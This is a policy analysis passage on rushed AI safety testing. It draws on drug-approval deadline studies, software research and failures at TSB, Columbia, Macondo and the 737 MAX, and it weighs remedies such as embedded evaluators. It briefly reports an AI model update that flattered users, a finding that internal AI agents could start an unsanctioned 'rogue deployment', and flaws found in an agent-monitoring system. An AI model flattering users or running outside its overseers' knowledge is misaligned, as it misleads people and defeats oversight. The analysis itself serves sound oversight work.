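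| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | Near the deadline | Any safety event | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Cohen and colleagues | In December, US | Reported adverse effects | 1.23 (1.00 to 1.51) |
| Cohen and colleagues | In December, EU | Reported adverse effects | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.32) |
| Cohen and colleagues | In the last days of a month, US | Reported adverse effects | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.42) |
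| Cohen and colleagues | In the last days of a month, EU | Reported adverse effects | 1.08 (1.00 to 1.17) |

Two of the four calendar results fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the details fit what one would expect if haste were the cause. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more reported adverse effects, while European drugs approved that week did not. December drugs did even worse in years when December accounted for an unusually large share of approvals.

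The researchers also tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators save the hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs *due* for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others, and the excess appeared only in drugs that regulators approved that month. This counts against the idea that companies timed risky applications to come due in December.

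Counts of adverse effects are a rough measure, because popular drugs attract more reports and a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. The American results held when the researchers adjusted for the size of the market. Their estimate of deaths is less certain. They multiply 77 December approvals a year by roughly 1,200 reports per drug, take 20 per cent of the total as the excess, and count the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death. This gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise it to 9,000. All these figures rest on the assumption that every excess report of a death represents a death that a less hurried review would have prevented. The researchers say they cannot measure how many patients benefited from faster approvals, so they do not claim that the rush did more harm than good.

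### A deadline and a shorter review are different things

These studies mostly measure the effects of deadlines, so they are limited evidence that fast reviews are dangerous. A deadline fixes when work must end, but it may leave plenty of time, and a review can be short without a deadline.

American reviews have become much shorter. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 Act to 9.9 months after another law in 2012. If shorter reviews were dangerous in themselves, drugs approved after the Act should have needed more warnings. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after it and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. (Nardinelli, who disputed the deadline studies, was one of them.)

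The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fees paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so a review that took fewer months did not necessarily take fewer hours of work.

The 2017 study of 222 medicines shows most clearly the difference between finishing a review early and running up against a deadline. Medicines approved near the deadline had more safety events, but those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer, at 0.46 times the rate of the rest (0.24 to 0.87). This is probably because the FDA could approve medicines quickly when the evidence was clear, not because quick reviews made them safer. A review that ends on the last permitted day may have ended because time ran out rather than because the reviewers were satisfied.

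If deadlines do cause harm, it may come from the last stage of the work. Carpenter's team cites a 2003 survey by a government inspector, in which FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. It is less certain that this was especially true of last-minute approvals, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

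### Software written under pressure

The daily work of software development is more like AI testing, but software researchers have seldom been able to count harms as drug researchers do. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, screened 5,414 sources and reviewed the 102 relevant ones. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure made developers more productive but lowered the quality of their work. The pressure usually came from a bad estimate of how much work the project needed, which fits the planning fallacy.

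A team can complete more tests per day while doing each one less carefully. Even if OpenAI's testing has become more efficient, as the company claims, higher output does not show that quality has held up.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, used projects at a large international technology company to test many managers' belief that moderate pressure helps and only severe pressure does damage. They expected a U-shaped curve, in which some pressure reduces a project's time and effort and too much increases them. They found this curve for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure, and suggested that clients' involvement in the projects might have cancelled out the benefits of a tight schedule. Because they held quality constant when measuring time and effort, even the budget result does not show that moderate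 pressure leaves quality unharmed.

Robert Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) presents a mathematical model of why quality suffers. The developers in the model care about good work but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A developer who runs out of time can admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. Developers take the shortcut if being late would hurt them more than doing bad work.

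Austin shows that a more generous deadline does not always protect quality. With extra time, fewer developers are likely to run late, but those who do look incompetent, so they have more reason to hide the problem by taking shortcuts. Suppose doing bad work would harm a developer by 3 units and being the only person late would harm him by 5. He takes the shortcut. If half the team is also late, being late might harm him by only 2, so he admits it. Austin therefore concludes that very aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts, because missing them is no disgrace. Austin also finds that companies do better when they let the estimated finish date differ from the deadline.

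This result comes from a model, not from measurements of real developers. It depends on managers forgiving people for missing an aggressive deadline, which a company with a public launch date may be unwilling to do. The model also leaves out people who complain openly, as the testers of GPT-4o did.

### What this predicts for AI testing

If deadlines affect AI testing as they affect drug review, the reason testing stopped is a more useful warning sign than the number of days it lasted. A ten-day test that ended when the evaluators were satisfied should worry people less than a six-week test that ended on the morning of a launch announced a month earlier. System cards sometimes give the length of a test but hardly ever the reason it ended.

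The drug studies also suggest that deadlines will mainly harm the work that comes last. For an AI model, that work is checking the results, getting a second opinion from outsiders and deciding what safeguards the results call for. This fits the reports about GPT-4o, where the checking of results reportedly went unfinished. Austin's model suggests that testers may also take shortcuts that outsiders would find hard to see, such as not rereading the transcripts or accepting a suspicious failure without rerunning the test. Anthropic describes a roughly similar shortcut when it admits that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

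These findings don't favour the view that shortened testing is a violation. An FDA reviewer who approved a drug on the last day broke no rule by meeting the target, but the drug may still have been less safe as a result. By contrast, a developer who takes one of Austin's shortcuts under pressure commits a situational violation if he knowingly skips a step that a procedure requires, even though his manager may sincerely believe the work is complete.

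The size of the drug effects cannot be carried over to AI. Deadlines could have a larger effect in AI because a developer judges its own product and profits from an early launch, while the FDA is an outside regulator that earns nothing from drug sales. But a developer can change a model on its own servers more easily than a regulator can change a drug's label and doctors' habits.

The FDA's review period also starts when the application arrives, so if a company's clinical trials overrun by five months, the reviewers still have their full six or ten months. AI testers lose time when training overruns, so they often face both a deadline and a shorter test. The drug studies mainly concern the deadline and may understate the combined effect. The December rush is the closest match to an AI launch in these studies, because its deadline also isn't imposed from outside and doesn't depend on how much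 work remains.

Researchers could not yet repeat these studies on AI models. The drug researchers had hundreds of products, known approval dates and national systems for reporting harm. AI developers have launched far fewer frontier models, and they seldom publish the dates such a study would need. Safety frameworks also deal mainly with harms that are meant never to happen, so the count would probably be zero for both well-tested and badly tested models. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as dangerous abilities that a developer discovers only after release.

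## What compressed testing led to in banking, spaceflight, drilling and aviation

When harms are too rare to count, investigators can still learn from a single failure if they obtain the schedules, test reports and emails behind it. They obtained such records after a British bank's computer migration, the loss of a space shuttle, an oil-well blowout and two airliner crashes.

### TSB's migration weekend

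Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB moved most of its operations and the accounts of about five million customers to a new computer system. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and still used Lloyds' system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, later fined TSB. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), which gives its reasons for the fine, states that TSB could have stayed on Lloyds' system until 2024.

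Sabadell, a Spanish bank that bid for TSB in March 2015, set the deadline. It wanted to move TSB to a British version of its own platform by the end of 2017 and expected to save about £160 million a year. A paper for TSB's board described the plan as "designed back from" that date. Planners call this working from right to left, which means fixing the end date and fitting the tasks in before it, instead of adding up estimates of how long each task will take. TSB allowed two years, although nobody in Britain had built a new platform of this kind in under three.

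The first full plan, in March 2016, scheduled most of the tests to run one after another. By then the design work was three months late, but the finish date stayed the same.

| Work | March 2016 plan | October 2017 plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance tests, in which staff check that each function works | Done by March 2017 | Mostly done by December 2017 | Finished in April 2018 |
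| The same tests on real customer data | August 2017 | December 2017 | Finished in April 2018 |
| Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after later code changes | No separate phase | January 2018 | No separate phase |
| Non-functional tests of speed, capacity, security and recovery | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | Finished on 17 April 2018 |
| Migration | 5 November 2017 | 15 March 2018 at the earliest | 20 to 22 April 2018 |

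As the early phases slipped, TSB ran them alongside the later ones. This saves time only if the phases do not depend on each other. Repairing a payment function, for example, may invalidate a capacity test that passed the day before. Some of TSB's capacity tests also failed because the functions they needed were unfinished. Staff had to repeat those tests, which used up more of the time the overlap was supposed to save.

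The PRA warned TSB about the overlap in December 2016. In July 2017 it wrote that pushing so much work into the final months "could put pressure on TSB to cut corners".

TSB postponed the migration that September. The board heard that the November date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly. Nine days later, before finishing a new plan, TSB publicly promised to migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

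An outside consultancy had just calculated that, at the current rate, the acceptance tests would take another 33 weeks, or 23 weeks if TSB ran fewer of them. The new plan allowed about 15 weeks from the date of that forecast. It assumed that programmers would fix faults much faster than before and that testers would find no new ones in the bank's business functions. The PRA found no analysis in the plan to support these assumptions.

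The new plan had 15 guiding principles to limit risk. In January 2018 TSB's risk team advised that an April migration would make three of them difficult to follow: less overlap between phases, a clean trial transfer of data before the dress rehearsals, and a separate phase of regression tests. TSB kept the April date and gave up all three. It did some regression testing within other phases but had no time for a separate regression phase.

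By March, staff were sorting the remaining functions into those TSB needed on the first day and those it could postpone or replace with a manual workaround. The law firm Slaughter and May, which the bank commissioned to investigate, counted 5,359 open defects on 10 April, 840 of them in the two most serious classes. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reports that the firm counted 4,424 still open at the launch. TSB got almost the same total but said only 98 of the defects concerned the migration. Slaughter and May replied that the bank had wrongly excluded several major categories.

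In early April, executives also asked the risk team to conclude its reviews, partly because they were distracting people from the launch and partly because nobody would have time to act on new findings.

### One data centre instead of two

The most damaging gap was in a test of whether the system could cope with large numbers of customers. TSB had built two data centres to share the work. A device called a load balancer would send each customer to one centre, which would handle the whole visit. If either centre failed, the other could take over.

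TSB planned to run the load test across both data centres. But one was already serving cash machines and other live services, and a full test would have cut these off for three or four hours. Sabis, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, proposed testing only the other centre. TSB's testing forum had decided on 28 February to test both, but the bank's IT staff later accepted the proposal informally and without recording it, reasoning that if the system could carry the load on one centre, it would manage easily on two.

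That would have been sound if capacity had been the only possible problem. After the launch, the load balancer sometimes logged a customer in at one centre and sent the next request to the other, which had no record of the login. Customers saw a message that their session had expired. A test with one centre could not produce this fault because every request went to that centre.

TSB narrowed the test to protect customers already using the live services, and the deadline contributed indirectly. The bank had planned to get a separate copy of the system, on which it could have tested both centres without disturbing anybody, but it postponed this until after the launch because it needed the equipment for extra trial data transfers. According to Tech Monitor, TSB also lowered the load target for internet banking after the service missed the original one.

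The full test report reached the bank's executives on the afternoon of 17 April, the day before the board met. It mentioned that testers had used only one data centre, but presented this as a reason for confidence, since the live system would have twice the capacity. The board's main briefing was 972 pages long.

The data transfer worked. But *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reports that nearly two million people could not get into their accounts. Many phoned or went to a branch instead, overwhelming the phone lines and branches. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the FCA, which regulates banks' conduct towards customers, records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress. TSB had no way back to Lloyds' system and did not return to normal until December.

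### Who knew what at TSB

Slaughter and May concluded that "the platform was not ready" and that Sabis was not ready to run it. The firm also found that TSB's trials with real users were too small to expose problems that would appear with the whole customer base, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

In a statement published with the report, TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of it and said that its board had relied on nine successful rehearsals and earlier partial launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. This reply is better evidence that the directors were sincere than that they were careful, because some of the suppliers' assurances described work they expected to finish, and the executives who vouched for the load tests were relying on the IT department's account of them.

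The two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million because it settled early, according to the Bank of England. The PRA found that TSB had broken two general rules, which require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise its affairs responsibly. Neither rule sets how long a bank must test a computer system, but, as in negligence law, a broad duty was enough to establish a breach.

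The bank's decisions need to be classified individually. Managers who dropped the regression phase knowingly departed from a written principle because time had run out. This was a situational violation in the looser sense if the principles were binding, but closer to a trade-off if they were only guidance, since executives told the board about the change before the launch. A director's question had prompted the paper on the subject, and the board asked for assurance that the amount of testing was reasonable. It was told to expect an answer on 18 April, the day it had to decide.

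The load test decision was mainly a mistake, because the IT staff wrongly thought it was purely technical and added no risk. They also bypassed the committee that should have made the decision, but if they did not realise it was the committee's to make, this was unintentional non-compliance. Slaughter and May called the IT chief's assessment "ill-judged", and the PRA later fined him personally over his supervision of the outsourced work. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, says in Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) that if the findings are right, Sabis "rolled the dice" and he and the board never heard about it.

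### Columbia and the date for Node 2

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

NASA was then planning to launch Node 2 on 19 February 2004. This connecting module would complete the American core of the International Space Station, and meeting the date meant flying ten missions in 16 months. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure" from an "artificial requirement" to deliver the module on time. The White House and Congress had put NASA on probation after years of overspending, and launching on time would show that it had reformed. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, quotes the board's finding that NASA "brushed aside" suggestions that the date would be hard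 to meet.

Columbia is a looser parallel than TSB because NASA let flights continue during an unfinished investigation rather than cutting tests short. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster rocket during another shuttle's launch. Managers asked engineers to study the problem but allowed two more missions to fly before the study was due, and the second was Columbia's final flight.

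Under NASA's own design requirements, the tank was not supposed to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but it had shed foam on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because every shuttle hit by foam had come home, managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. This was a routine violation in the safety scientists' sense, and it had begun long before anyone chose a date for Node 2. During Columbia's final flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

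Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the board that investigated the Columbia accident, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot (quoted in Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). A company's assurance that its testers were not rushed is therefore weak evidence if it comes only from managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the accident was "not a random event" and traced it to the programme's history and management. It treated the deadline as one cause among several. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) also lists politics, budgets and complacency. The board thought the deadline might have influenced how managers judged the foam problem, but it could not show that they would have grounded the shuttle without that deadline.

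### Decisions that saved time at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The crew had nearly finished the well, which was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. Every extra day on the rented rig was expensive, although BP had no public launch date to meet.

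*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, lists nine decisions that increased risk, each of which had a safer alternative. The commission judged that seven of the nine saved time and was unsure about the other two.

Three of the decisions concerned tests of the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. Halliburton, the cement contractor, may have pumped the cement before it had the final laboratory results on whether the mixture was stable. BP then sent home specialists who had been waiting on the rig to check the finished cement with instruments. The job seemed to have gone well, and BP's guidance did not require the check in that case.

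The last test lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flowed in. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising. The men in charge accepted a theory that explained the reading away, took a second reading on a different pipe, and declared the test a success. No federal rule required the test or explained how to interpret it, and BP had no detailed procedure for it, so the men made a disastrous mistake but did not break a rule about what counted as a pass.

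The commission wrote that choosing a quicker method is not inherently wrong if it is equally safe, but it faulted BP for having no reliable way to check that. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said his team had not found anyone who consciously chose money over safety. On this account, the decisions were errors that management failed to catch.

A federal judge took a harsher view than the commission in 2014. He found BP grossly negligent and thought a wish to save time and money had driven many of its decisions. Because the commission and the court examined largely the same events, their disagreement suggests that even a full inquiry, with emails and sworn testimony, may not settle whether a shortcut was an error or something worse, and there is far less evidence about AI companies' motives.

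### The 737 MAX and undue pressure

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House transportation committee lists pressure on schedules and costs first among the themes of its investigation. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing cut the working hours planned for regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, for flight-test support and for a flight-deck simulator.

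The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked the company's work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and had no questions specifically about MCAS, but Boeing had the results before the MAX carried any passengers. No AI developer has published a comparable survey, although one would be cheap to run.

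Some at Boeing also knew of specific problems. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2017 the company discovered that the warning meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It decided that the fault did not affect safety, scheduled a repair for 2020 and kept delivering planes. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

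Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had met the certification rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because rules that such an aircraft could satisfy were plainly inadequate. It blamed engineers' wrong assumptions, managers' secrecy and weak oversight by the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The deception was deliberate rather than a mistake, but it was meant mainly to avoid expensive pilot training, not to shorten a test.

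Boeing delivered the first 737 MAX slightly ahead of schedule. A project can therefore stay on schedule and still have too little testing, if its managers planned to cut testing from the start.

### What recurs, and how much of it appears in AI testing

The same few developments appear in several of these cases, though only TSB shows nearly all of them.

| Development | Clearest example | What is known about AI testing |
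|---|---|---|
| Testing absorbs earlier delays | TSB's late acceptance tests used up the time for load tests | OpenAI's team saw weeks ahead that time for GPT-4o would be tight, but nobody has reported that training overran |
| Phases overlap | TSB tested capacity while programmers were still changing functions | A source said that OpenAI was still refining o1 after its release |
| Scope narrows | TSB tested one data centre, and BP skipped the cement check | Sources said that OpenAI left out promised tests on specially trained models |
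| Doubts become known issues | Boeing scheduled a repair of the faulty warning for 2020 | OpenAI launched a flattering update although expert testers felt that something was off |
| An uneventful launch makes the next shortcut easier | NASA grew used to foam strikes | Some testers had less than a week for o3, a year after the complaints about GPT-4o |

The AI evidence is strongest for the third and fourth of these, because OpenAI has confirmed that testers were uneasy and has not said that it ran the missing tests. Even for these two, the update that made the model flatter users had no known deadline. The timing fits the last one, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the uneventful launch of GPT-4o made its managers more willing to hurry o3.

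Overlap needs more care, because testing checkpoints during training is often good practice. It resembles TSB's overlap only if the developer then changes the model significantly and doesn't repeat the tests. TSB's regression phase was meant to catch problems caused by such changes, and the equivalent for an AI model is to rerun the important tests on the final version.

The organisations differed most in how much they knew about what they were leaving out. TSB left out a specific test that it had scheduled. The FCA concluded that running the test would probably have revealed the fault, although the PRA said only that the bank had lost an opportunity to find some of the problems. No one has made a similar finding about an AI model.

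TSB also could not undo its launch, whereas OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. TSB's experience is therefore a better guide to open-weight models and irreversible harms than to ordinary faults in a model that a company runs on its own servers.

### Rushed projects that ended well

All four projects became famous because they failed. A list of failures cannot show how often hurried work fails, and may not show that hurry makes failure more likely. If 80 per cent of large projects were rushed and rushing did no harm, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that four failures picked at random had all been rushed. These four were not picked at random, since they are well known partly as examples of schedule pressure.

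Rushed projects also succeed. In August 1968 NASA decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. The Saturn V rocket had shaken badly and suffered engine failures on its previous flight, which was uncrewed. Engineers tested their repairs on the ground, but there was no time for another uncrewed flight. The mission went almost perfectly.

Three years after the Columbia disaster, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reported that NASA had again delivered a redesigned shuttle fuel tank before finishing its safety tests. The agency's chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had fixed a remaining foam problem. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely.

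Discovery's launch came closer to an honest trade-off than any of the four failures. Griffin had the authority to wait, the two officials put their objections on record, and the public knew about the disagreement before the launch. The crew could also have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The safe return does not prove that the risk was small. But Griffin knew what he was accepting, whereas TSB's directors did not know that they were accepting an untested connection between two data centres.

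The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 show how to save time without losing assurance. Developers overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The risk they took was mainly financial, because they would have had to throw the doses away if a vaccine had failed. Pfizer and Moderna still tested whether their vaccines were safe in trials of about 44,000 and 30,000 people respectively, and the American regulator asked for a median of two months of observation after the last dose.

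Sabadell had already moved seven banks to its platform in Spain, which helps explain why it thought it could do the same with TSB in Britain. But those migrations used a system that already worked, while TSB's needed a new version, new data centres and 85 suppliers, so the earlier moves were weaker evidence than Sabadell assumed. A developer may make the same error if it judges a much more capable model by the smooth launches of its predecessors.

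These successes rule out any claim that a short testing window usually leads to disaster. They are too few, and too different from one another, to give a failure rate for AI launches. The failures can show how a deadline causes harm in a particular case. TSB is the most useful failure because investigators could trace the problem from the planned test to the fault the test would probably have caught. Columbia is the least useful because NASA had tolerated falling foam for two decades before the deadline existed.

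A run of uneventful launches is also weaker evidence of safety than the people responsible for them believe. The shuttle had flown 112 times before Columbia's last mission without foam destroying one. If the risk was the same on every flight, that record was still consistent with a risk of up to 2.6 per cent per flight, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An AI developer with 12 uneventful launches could rule out only a risk above 22 per cent per launch, assuming it would have noticed any harm.

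## Which remedies fit each diagnosis

Safety regulators classify failures mainly so that employers can choose the right response. For mistakes, HSE recommends training based on good procedures. For violations, it recommends making rules practical, explaining the reasons for them, and designing the job so that nobody needs to break them. HSA advises employers to remove the reasons for cutting corners, including unrealistic workloads and targets. It also lists closer supervision, a form of enforcement, but this helps only if the worker is able to comply.

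For AI testing, a situational violation calls for more time, more staff or a different person in charge of the launch date. A trade-off calls for disclosure and a decision about who may accept the risk. An error calls for better tests and better knowledge of how long they take.

### When training finishes 14 days late

Suppose a company plans 28 days of tests between the end of training and the launch, but training finishes 14 days late. The company can keep either the launch date or the full 28 days of tests.

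| | Fixed launch date | Fixed testing window |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | 14 days | 28 days |
| Launch | On the planned day | 14 days late |
| Cost to the company | Little at first, but more if a missed fault appears later | Two weeks of delayed sales, and perhaps a lead over a rival |
| Cost to the testers | Longer hours or unfinished tests | A two-week wait for the model |
| Cost to the public | A greater chance that nobody notices a danger before release | Two more weeks with the older model |

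If the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, delaying the launch by two weeks would cost up to $70 million. The company's finance staff can easily calculate this figure, but nobody can calculate the cost of skipping the tests. Much of the harm the tests might have prevented would also fall on people outside the company. A manager who considers only the costs he can measure will therefore keep the original launch date.

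The company also has options between these two. It could test for 21 days and launch a week late, or release an older version it has already tested. It could also have planned a 14-day reserve, though this would have helped only if managers had not used it for extra training.

### How the wrong remedy fails

Suppose the company's procedure requires 28 days of tests, but the launch date leaves only 14 and the testers can't move it. A stricter procedure or a threat of discipline gives them no more time, and it gives them a reason to record hurried checks as complete. Extra staff can read more transcripts but can do little to speed up steps that have to happen in order. It would help more to let someone who isn't responsible for the launch, such as the head of safety, move the date. Penalties make more sense for an executive who could have moved the date and knowingly broke the procedure to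 beat a rival.

If no rule requires 28 days and the executive knows what a 14-day test will miss, the company should publish what it left out of the testing, and someone who does not profit from an early launch should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Teaching the executive to estimate better would not help.

Disclosure won't correct an executive who sincerely believes that 14 days of testing are enough, because he will report that the testing was adequate. More time might not help either. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched its flattering update, so another two weeks of the same tests would probably not have caught the problem. Such a company needs to find out what its tests miss. It could begin by recording the day testers made each serious finding. If a third of the findings over several launches came after day 14, the executive would have good reason to change his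 mind.

Often nobody will know which diagnosis is right. When training falls behind schedule, the company could therefore ask whoever decides to keep the launch date to write down that day which tests will be cut, whether a rule requires them and why the launch can't be delayed. This would take perhaps an hour and would preserve the kind of evidence that was missing in the dispute over GPT-4o.

### Minimum windows and common standards

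A minimum window, such as the EU code's example of 20 business days, fits the situational diagnosis because it protects testers from a date that somebody else chose. It can also address a trade-off, if lawmakers decide that a company should not make that choice alone. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations require the developer's staff to spend time overseeing them and may disrupt release schedules. The code's figure did not quickly become normal practice. Before enforcement began, several outside tests still lasted only about a week.

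A company could evade a minimum testing window by starting the clock early. In the example, it could give testers an unfinished checkpoint 14 days before training ends and claim they had their 28 days. The rule would need to specify which version starts the clock and how much the company may change that version afterwards.

METR warns that tests just before launch come too late, and this applies even if a company really does test for 28 days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

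A standard that applies to every developer would also address executives' objection that they can't wait because their rivals won't. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause in training and testing as a reason for common standards.

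InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits. The proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside it would matter.

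At the start of December this was still a proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Some delays do not require common standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any security incident.

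### Assessment by the calendar

METR has tried assessing companies at regular intervals instead of only when they launch a model. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment "much more promising" for judging misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release.

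This remedy assumes that the pressure on testers comes from the launch date. If an assessment is due on 1 June, a 14-day delay in training does not shorten the assessment. The assessment date is still a deadline, and the drug studies suggest that deadlines themselves can do harm. But no product has to wait for the assessment, so the company has less reason to rush it.

A company could evade assessments done on a fixed schedule by launching a much more capable model just after the assessors finish. Scheduled assessments therefore work best alongside tests of individual models, and METR does both. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second company-wide exercise from August to October 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

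The findings may also arrive too late to affect a particular launch. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and originally found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR published this finding on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the most capable model that Anthropic's argument covered, so it could improve only Anthropic's later decisions.

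### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to bring them in. An evaluator who waits for the final version of a model may lose half their time to a 14-day overrun, but one who has followed the model since early in training gets 14 more days with it.

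Embedding outside evaluators also fits the other two diagnoses. They may notice that a test is missing, which helps with errors, and they can tell the public what assurance the company gave up, which helps with trade-offs. But the reported terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, and do not let them delay a launch.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started work. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The two arrangements described in most detail differ considerably.

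| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only the agreed claims, models and periods |
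| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not findings simply because they are unfavourable |
| Progress by December 2026 | Access had begun | Agreement announced, with no start date given |

The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

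Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

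One of the narrower agreements fits the error diagnosis well. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

There is some evidence that embedded evaluators find problems. In a three-week pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found flaws in the company's system for monitoring AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot does not show whether embedded evaluators can prevent a rushed launch.

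A company can weaken independent review by choosing friendly evaluators, giving them narrow questions or controlling what they publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

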